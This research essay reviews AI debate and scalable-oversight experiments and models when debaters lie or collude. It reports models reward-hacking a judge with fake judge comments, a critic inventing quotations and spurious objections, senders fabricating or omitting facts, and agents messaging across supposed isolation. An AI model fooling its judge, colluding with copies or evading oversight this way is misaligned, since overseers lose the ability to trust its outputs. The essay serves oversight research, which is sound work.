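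Most debate experiments measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this measure can mislead. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would usually be right. But that judge would have believed it just as readily if it had lied.

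Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what an AI system would earn by arguing for the truth and by arguing for a falsehood. They run each question twice, telling the system to defend the true answer once and the false answer once. If the judge gives the defended answer a probability of p(true) in the first run and p(false) in the second, the measure is

log p(true) − log p(false).

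With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, it is 0, because telling the truth brings no more reward than lying.

The published results use squared errors instead of logarithms, which become infinite when a probability is 0. The measure then equals 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), with a maximum of 2. The last column gives each result in percentage points of the judge's confidence.

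| What the judge hears | Agent score difference | Extra confidence from arguing for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.235 | 62 points |
| One argument for one answer | 1.229 | 61 points |
| One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
| Sequential debate, 2 turns | 1.387 | 69 points |
| Sequential debate, 4 turns | 1.366 | 68 points |
| Simultaneous debate, 2 turns | 1.383 | 69 points |
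| Simultaneous debate, 4 turns | 1.423 | 71 points |

Debate did best, but neither the order of speaking nor the number of turns made a significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that their questions may have been too simple, since the theory behind debate predicts that extra turns help only with harder problems. The first row supports this warning, as the judge, GPT-4o mini, already favoured the right answer by 62 points before anybody spoke. Debate added only 6 to 9 points, which left little room for the order to matter. The experiment was also small, with 100 questions and one judge.

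### The advantage of the last word

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, did find that order matters. They used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They first asked four models for their own views, repeating and rewording the questions, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers were consistent.

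Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge as someone likely to disagree with its view, then chose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that the described judge would favor. The description was fictitious, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective.

One model chose its side and spoke first. Its opponent argued the other side and saw each argument before replying. Each pair of models held 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would have picked the second speaker about 145 times. The second speaker won significantly more often than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. At the usual 5% level, 163 wins out of 290, or 56%, would be significant, so the bias could still be small.

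Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to the order. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack, and nobody can answer its final argument. But the first speaker may also have tended to have the weaker side. Suppose most models think that duty should come before revenge. A model that expects a vengeful judge chooses to defend revenge and speaks first, which leaves duty to the second speaker. If the real judge also prefers duty, the model defending duty would win whoever spoke first. The researchers had each model in a pair open some debates, which rules out a difference in skill between the models but not a difference in the strength of their sides.

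The judge's own views probably also affected the experiment's other main result, that all four models were more persuasive when defending what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' moral views, they would have done better when defending their beliefs, even if their arguments were no stronger. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so defending a belief did not seem to improve the arguments.

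If judges do favour the last word, they undermine the burden of proof in Vaccari's model. The burden works because the second speaker gains nothing by meeting it with a false report. Suppose the judge in the courtroom example unknowingly adds 0.2 to whatever the defence reports. Under the strict burden, the defence can now win by reporting 0.8 instead of 1. If the client is guilty and the state is −0.1, the defence loses 0.9 by lying but gains 1 from the acquittal, so it lies. The light burden fails in more cases. A defence lawyer facing a true accusation used to break even by lying, but now gains 0.2. The prosecutor can no longer count on winning with the truth, so has less reason to tell it.

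A judge who favours the first speaker creates the opposite problem. If she subtracts 0.2 from the defence's report, the defence must report 1.2 to meet the strict burden. When the client is innocent and the state is 0.1, doing so costs the defence 1.1, more than an acquittal is worth. A prosecutor can then make a false accusation and expect no effective reply.

A trainer who knew the size of the bias could adjust the burden to cancel it, but the experiments disagree even on its direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged model-written debates about detective stories. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten either way. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may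 come from the stories rather than the order. *When Order Matters* (2026) also reports an advantage for speaking first, but in discussions where three models answer in turn and the majority decides. A strong model influenced two weaker ones more when it spoke before them than after them.

Many researchers avoid the problem by having both debaters write each round's arguments at the same time. Carro, Mester and colleagues did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) because of the earlier evidence of bias. Each debater can still answer what the other said in previous rounds, but neither can answer the other's final argument, so either could save a false claim for the last round.

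### When a reply helps the judge

Two experiments from 2024 gave different impressions of how much debate helps a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate improved the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also used tasks where the judge could see all the material, including maths and coding problems, and found weaker effects or none on those. When only the debaters could see the text, they may have helped mainly by finding evidence for the judge rather than by exposing each other's mistakes.

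In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps even when nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

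Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked its claims. In one of the pairings where it did not help, the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. This judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% of those with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

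In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with or without further rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Vaccari's protocol also needs only one reply. However, the critics in this experiment were free to agree with the proposer, and no training had rewarded them for winning. The experiment therefore shows that a reply can inform a judge, but it does not show that critics with opposed interests will give informative replies.

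Carro and colleagues (2026) assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue opposite sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and compared human judges with model judges. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single adviser did not improve it. Even after debate, their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

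Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the second change was not quite statistically significant. When panels of similar model judges discussed the debates afterwards, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges who were right had been more confident.

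### Training a model to face a critic

In these experiments, models played assigned roles but were not trained on the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models on the results, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes, and RLAIF is training in which that judge is an AI model. Working at Google DeepMind, they used difficult maths problems with known answers, but did not show the answers to the judge or use them in training.

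Alice writes a solution, Bob sees it and writes a critique, and a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles and is trained in both, while the judge stays fixed.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

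Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice directly on the correct answers. The critic's 2.1-point advantage is modest, and preventing the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall on a task with no known answers.

Bob didn't become honest, even though his standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his criticisms were about steps that Alice really had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Bob had no reason to concede because he risked nothing by objecting, whereas Vaccari's second speaker would lose something by replying falsely.

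In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. If Bob can defeat true and false claims alike, Alice has no incentive to make true ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped Bob from winning this way, but they also kept him from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They report that in a similar experiment with a Qwen3 model, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

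Whether a reply helped depended on the judge. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. So letting the first speaker reply may be most useful when the judge can't check the second speaker's claims, although Alice also used her extra turn to make accusations and write in capital letters.

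In another test, the researchers used the known answers to decide Bob's rewards. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when rewarded for judging them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Vaccari's model assumes that an honest second speaker can always make the report that wins, whereas Bob could learn to recognise the truth and still have trouble getting the judge to accept it.

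### Models that report without an opponent

Some experiments test how language models report when nobody can answer them. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of a lone cheap-talk expert who sees a number between 0 and 1. The instructions said the expert wanted the receiver's choice to be higher than that number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

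When the bias is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models revealed far more, usually reporting the true number plus their bias, so a model given 0.50 would report 0.62. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the equilibrium. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

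This is informative but not truthful, since every such report differs from the truth by the full bias. A receiver who believed the report would make exactly the choice the model was biased toward, but one who had learned the pattern could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth, as the decision makers in Minozzi and Woon's experiments seem to have done with human senders.

The models' openness also needn't reflect a commitment to honesty, because being vague would have hurt them as well as the receiver. Against a receiver who interprets messages correctly, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 by revealing the number and about 0.050 by reporting only whether it is above or below 0.26. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what models would do if they gained from being vague.

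*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents MixTalk, a game in which lying is riskier. One model, the sender, makes claims about a job applicant, an insurance case or a used car, and another, the receiver, can pay to check some of them. The sender pays for each claim and faces a penalty if a reliable check contradicts one. In tournaments between five models, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. Senders also shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the receiver could check.

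In an insurance example from Mahmud and colleagues, the sender reports a genuine lab test but omits the patient's risk factors. The receiver notices the gap and becomes more pessimistic, but still judges the claim too favourably. An opponent with the same file could have supplied the missing facts, but MixTalk has only one sender.

### What newer models may change

The experiments span models of very different ability, and their authors have not repeated the older ones with the newer models.

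| Experiment | Debaters or senders | Judge or receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini |
| Carro and colleagues, October 2025 | o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen3.5 (two sizes), gpt-oss-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | A smaller or earlier model, usually from the same family |
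| Hasani Balyani and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | A statistical procedure |
| Kenton and colleagues, August 2026 | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Carro and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, and eight models including GPT-5.2 |

The second-speaker advantage is the result that most needs replication, because it rests on a single judge model that was already old when the experiment appeared. A judge that checks arguments more carefully might not favour the second speaker. But newer debaters will also be better at misleading a judge, and Elasky and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the critic's ability relative to the judge's.

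Newer models may also become less open when they stand to gain from it. In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The older models almost never worked out where the intervals lay, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The newer models may have remembered the formula from their training data, but they could still produce the strategically vague report when prompted.

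## What happens when the senders' interests are closely aligned?

Two senders who want the same wrong decision can tell the same lie, and a judge who relies on them to contradict each other will believe it. When senders are aligned with each other, as two defence lawyers are, there is no opponent to answer the lie. The problem is less serious when senders are aligned with the receiver, like a doctor who wants the patient to recover, because they have less reason to lie.

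When the senders are opposed, one of them always wants the right verdict. Vaccari assumes that as θ rises, acquittal never becomes less attractive to any sender. A prosecutor who wants a conviction when θ is 0 therefore wants one in every guilty state, and a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal when θ is 0 wants one in every innocent state. With two defence lawyers, the receiver has no such guarantee, because both may want a guilty client acquitted.

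Senders with the same bias do less harm if they nearly agree with the receiver. Suppose two division heads each gain θ + 0.1 if the chief executive approves an investment, which she should approve only when θ is at least 0. They want the wrong decision only when θ is between −0.1 and 0. With the courtroom's lying costs, they gain from lying only when θ is between −0.05 and 0. At −0.06, each would gain 0.04 from approval but incur a lying cost of 0.06. They will still mislead her sometimes, but only about investments that are barely worth rejecting.

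### Two defence lawyers with one story

Suppose the judge hears two defence lawyers who each gain 1 from an acquittal, whatever the true state. In a truthful equilibrium she must believe any matching pair of reports, but she can convict when they differ.

Suppose the state is −0.4 and both lawyers report 0.1. The lie lowers each lawyer's payoff by 0.5 and the acquittal raises it by 1, so each gains 0.5. If one of them told the truth instead, the reports would differ, the judge would convict and that lawyer would get 0, so neither has a reason to switch. They would do even better if both reported 0, because that lie would lower each payoff by only 0.4.

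More generally, Vaccari's Proposition 3 states that no truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof when like-biased senders speak in turn. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of senders can gain from a joint deviation that its members would stick to. The concept, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, assumes that the senders can discuss their plans beforehand but cannot make binding agreements. A joint deviation therefore counts only if no member, and no smaller group of members, would gain by abandoning it.

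A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, is stricter because it requires that no group can make all its members better off by deviating together, even under an agreement they would later break. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither informed than if both did. Both informing is not a strong equilibrium, because the pair would gain by agreeing to stay silent, but it is coalition-proof, because each would then break that agreement and inform.

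The two defence lawyers' agreement doesn't have this weakness. The judge might try to create one by acquitting on some pairs of reports that don't match, so that one lawyer could save money by telling a smaller lie than planned. Vaccari's proof deals with this by taking all the pairs of reports that win an acquittal and leave both lawyers better off, keeping those that cost the first speaker least, and choosing from them the one that costs the second speaker least. Neither lawyer can do better by changing that plan alone. Such a plan always exists in close guilty states, because the judge has to believe matching reports.

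### When the lawyers can't confer

Senders biased in the same direction can be truthful if they report simultaneously and can't talk beforehand, because they can't agree on a lie. Under the same rule, a defence lawyer who expects a colleague to report −0.4 would lose 0.5 by reporting 0.1 and gain nothing, because the mismatch would lead to a conviction.

This protection can easily fail even when the lawyers can't talk to each other. Both know that 0 is the smallest report that could win an acquittal, so each might guess that the other will choose it. An innocent client is also convicted under this rule if either lawyer misreads the evidence.

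A third defence lawyer would solve the problem of mistakes, because the judge could side with the two who agree. A lone liar would also achieve nothing. If all three planned to report 0 in state −0.4, any one of them could save 0.4 by telling the truth and letting the other two win the case, so they would not all keep to the plan. But a plan between two of them would hold, because each would know that the lie fails if they back out. The third would tell the truth and still benefit from the acquittal.

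Lawyers for the same side who speak in turn can coordinate a lie without talking beforehand. Suppose the state is −0.4 and the first of two defence lawyers reports 0. The second hears this and can win by repeating it, at a cost of 0.4. The first can foresee that reply and therefore lies. Vaccari states Proposition 3 in terms of coalitions, but backward induction on his assumptions gives the stronger conclusion that like-biased senders who speak in turn have no truthful equilibrium even without collusion. Speaking in turn therefore leads lawyers for the same side to lie, although it keeps opposed lawyers honest by letting the second answer a lie.

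A judge who can hear only the defence can still demand a report of 1 before acquitting, as she could with a single lawyer. Demanding the same from a second defence lawyer would double the burden of exaggeration without giving her any new information. Vaccari accepts that an organisation needs two opposed experts to get the truth without this burden.

Vaccari notes that senders who share a bias can still be believed when they recommend the option they are biased against, even if lying carries no penalty. For example, if two division heads who usually want more spending both advise against an investment, they have no obvious reason to lie.

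### Why opposed lawyers can't make a deal

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may also meet before the trial, but no joint plan to lie would benefit them both. If the state is −0.4 and both report 0.1, the defence gains 0.5, while the prosecutor loses the conviction, which was worth 1, and another 0.5 for lying. Any such plan would either change the verdict, which hurts one of them, or leave it unchanged, in which case lying only lowers their payoffs.

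Vaccari states in Corollary 1 that the truthful equilibria he finds for opposed senders who speak in turn are strong, meaning that no group of players can all gain by agreeing to deviate together. They are therefore also coalition-proof. Including the judge in such an agreement wouldn't help, because she already gets the right verdict without giving anything up.

### Experts who lean the same way

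The same problem appears when senders can say anything without penalty and the decision is a number. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan prove that it never helps to consult two experts in turn if both are biased in the same direction.

Two experts with the same bias can exaggerate together when they speak in turn. Suppose both want the decision to be 0.1 above the state, and the receiver adopts the lower of their two figures. If they report simultaneously, neither can raise the decision alone and neither wants to lower it, so both can tell the truth. If they speak in turn and the state is 0.5, the first can say 0.6 and the second can repeat it, which gives both the decision they want.

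Krishna and Morgan also find that a debate with rebuttals can reveal everything only if the experts' biases are moderate. Each expert in a successful rebuttal debate is close to the receiver, but the experts are not aligned with each other, because one wants a decision slightly too high and the other wants one slightly too low. The finding is therefore compatible with Vaccari's result, where the lawyers can disagree about everything and aligned senders cause trouble.

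The closeness of the experts' interests matters because they can say anything at no cost. An expert who objects to a claim is restrained only by not wanting the decision to move too far. If each expert's bias were 0.3 instead of 0.1, an objection would have to differ from the claim by at least 0.6, which is impossible for a claim of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Vaccari's courtroom, the cost of lying restrains the second speaker instead, so the two lawyers' interests can be opposed to any degree.

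Results for like-biased senders vary across other models. In Battaglini's model with several questions, two experts who both want more of everything can still reveal the whole truth, as long as they don't want exactly the same mix. Lipman and Seppi's rule of believing a claim unless somebody refutes it fails if every speaker prefers the same false claim to the truth, because nobody will present the evidence against it.

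### How much opposition is enough?

Opposed senders need not care equally about the outcome. The calculations here are new and use Vaccari's courtroom, but he doesn't consider these cases.

Suppose an acquittal is worth 0.5 to the defence, perhaps because the lawyer is on a fixed fee and has many other clients. The judge thinks it is worth 1 to them and so applies the strict burden of 1. The state is 0.3, so the client is innocent, but the prosecutor reports a number just below 0. The defence would have to exaggerate by 0.7 to win a verdict worth 0.5, so it doesn't answer, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor gains 1 from the conviction and loses only about 0.3 by lying.

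If the judge knows the stake, she can set the burden at 0.5. The defence can then spend 0.2 to answer the accusation and win 0.5, so the prosecutor has no reason to make it. A guilty client's lawyer would still have to spend more than 0.5, and both lawyers tell the truth again.

This works however small the stake is. If an acquittal is worth 0.01 to the defence, a burden of 0.01 is enough, because a lawyer with so little to gain has little reason to lie. At a stake of 0, the defence has no interest in the verdict, so the judge can simply believe it.

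The danger comes from the difference between the burden and the true stake. The table uses the same assumption as before, that the prosecutor loses 1 if the defendant is acquitted.

| What an acquittal is worth to the defence | Burden the judge applies | Cases that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | Innocent clients with θ between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.1 | 1 | Innocent clients with θ between 0 and 0.9 |
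| 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | Guilty clients with θ between −0.5 and 0 |

Prosecutors can convict innocent people by lying when the burden is too high, and defence lawyers can get guilty people acquitted when it is too low.

Unequal stakes create another weakness if the lawyers can pay each other. Suppose the judge correctly sets the burden at 0.5 and the state is 0.3. The prosecutor could offer the defence 0.6 to leave a false accusation unanswered, which the defence would prefer to an acquittal worth 0.5. After the lie and the bribe, the prosecutor is left with 0.1, which is better than losing the case. If an acquittal were worth 1 to the defence, the prosecutor couldn't afford the bribe. Corollary 1 doesn't cover such deals, because coalition-proof and strong equilibria, as Vaccari uses them, leave out side payments.

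The worst case for the judge is a defence lawyer who secretly wants a conviction. The prosecutor can then falsely accuse any innocent client whose θ is below 1, and the judge will take the lack of an answer as confirmation. If she knew that she had heard only one side, she could demand a report of −1 or less from the prosecutor before convicting, and every verdict would be right.

### Debaters with other aims

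In AI debate, training systems on opposed rewards doesn't guarantee that they will have opposed goals, because a system may learn to value outcomes that the reward didn't measure.

A shared aim reduces a debater's stake in winning. Suppose a debater values a win at 1 but also values the judge's acceptance of a false answer at 0.2. When its opponent argues for that answer, the debater gains only 0.8 by winning. In the courtroom, a judge who assumed a stake of 1 would then be vulnerable to false accusations against innocent clients with θ between 0 and 0.2. If the debater valued the false answer at more than 1, it would rather lose to an opponent arguing for that answer than win.

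Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that even a correct verdict does not stop debaters from pursuing other aims. There is already reason to take this possibility seriously. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though these agents were not taking part in debates.

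Keeping debaters apart may also do less to stop them coordinating on a lie than it would with people. Two lawyers who can't confer have to guess which lie the other will choose, but two copies of the same model, given the same question, are likely to make the same guess.

### Debaters with the same blind spots

Debaters can also mislead the judge together without intending to. Vaccari's senders know the state exactly, but debaters may share a blind spot. If the state is 0.2 and both lawyers misread it as −0.1, both will honestly report −0.1 and the judge will convict an innocent client. She can't detect the error from their reports. Neither lawyer suspects a flaw, whereas an opponent facing an obfuscated argument at least knows that there is one somewhere.

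When one model argues both sides of a debate, the critic may accept the proposer's mistakes. Several recent papers have measured how often different models fail in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used questions about Colombia's legal system, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

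| Source | Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face, 349 models | How often two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 42% | 13% if they picked wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm, 71 models | The same | 60% | 33% if they picked wrong answers at random |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | How often models that are wrong choose the same wrong option | 87% | – |
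| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 3 models | Average correlation between forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |

Some wrong answers tempt people as well as models, so agreement above the 33% expected from random guessing doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Whatever the cause, if two models that were both wrong on Helm debated their chosen answers, they would have nothing to argue about 60% of the time. In the other 40%, their disagreement would at least warn the judge, although neither would be defending the right answer.

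The forecasting result also needs some caution, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human figures come from earlier research. But a correlation of 0.77 would leave little to gain from consulting more models. If the three models' errors are equally large on average, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with about 53% if the correlation were 0.2.

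Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, even when they have different developers and architectures. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another good model may be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

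A judge model can make the same mistakes as the debaters. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer. It especially overrated models from its own company.

These papers tested models answering questions separately, but a model asked to look for a flaw might find one it would otherwise miss. Shared blind spots limit what a copy of the proposer can catch, but a copy can still help, as copies did when they served as critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

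The Colombian results suggest that debate may have an advantage over voting. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If only one model is right, it loses the vote, but in a debate it could argue for its answer, though the judge would still have to recognise the better argument.

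### What can a judge do about it?

One possible solution is to use different models for the two sides. The results from Helm suggest that choosing another developer would make only a small difference by itself, so a trainer could instead measure which models tend to fail on different questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in how models seem to produce their answers help predict which ones fail together. But two very different models may also differ in skill, and the better debater might then win with the worse answer.

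Another approach is to make the stakes known. An AI debater's trainer sets its rewards, and so knows more about them than a judge usually knows about a lawyer's motives. But if the debater has hidden aims, they can still change how much a win is worth to it.

A third is to include at least one party who is truly opposed to the others. Vaccari notes that his result for opposed senders who speak in turn extends to larger groups, even if some senders are on the same side. Suppose two defence lawyers speak first in state −0.4 and both report 0.1. A prosecutor who speaks last can answer with −1, a report that would not be worth making if the client were innocent. This report costs the prosecutor 0.6 and wins a conviction worth 1. Each defence lawyer's lie cost 0.5 and failed, so both would have done better to tell the truth.

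A trainer who isn't sure that any particular debater is opposed could add more debaters. If each had an 80% chance of being opposed, independently of the others, there would be a 99.2% chance that at least one of three was opposed. But if all three came from the same training process, and either all or none of them had acquired the same hidden aim, the chance would still be 80%.
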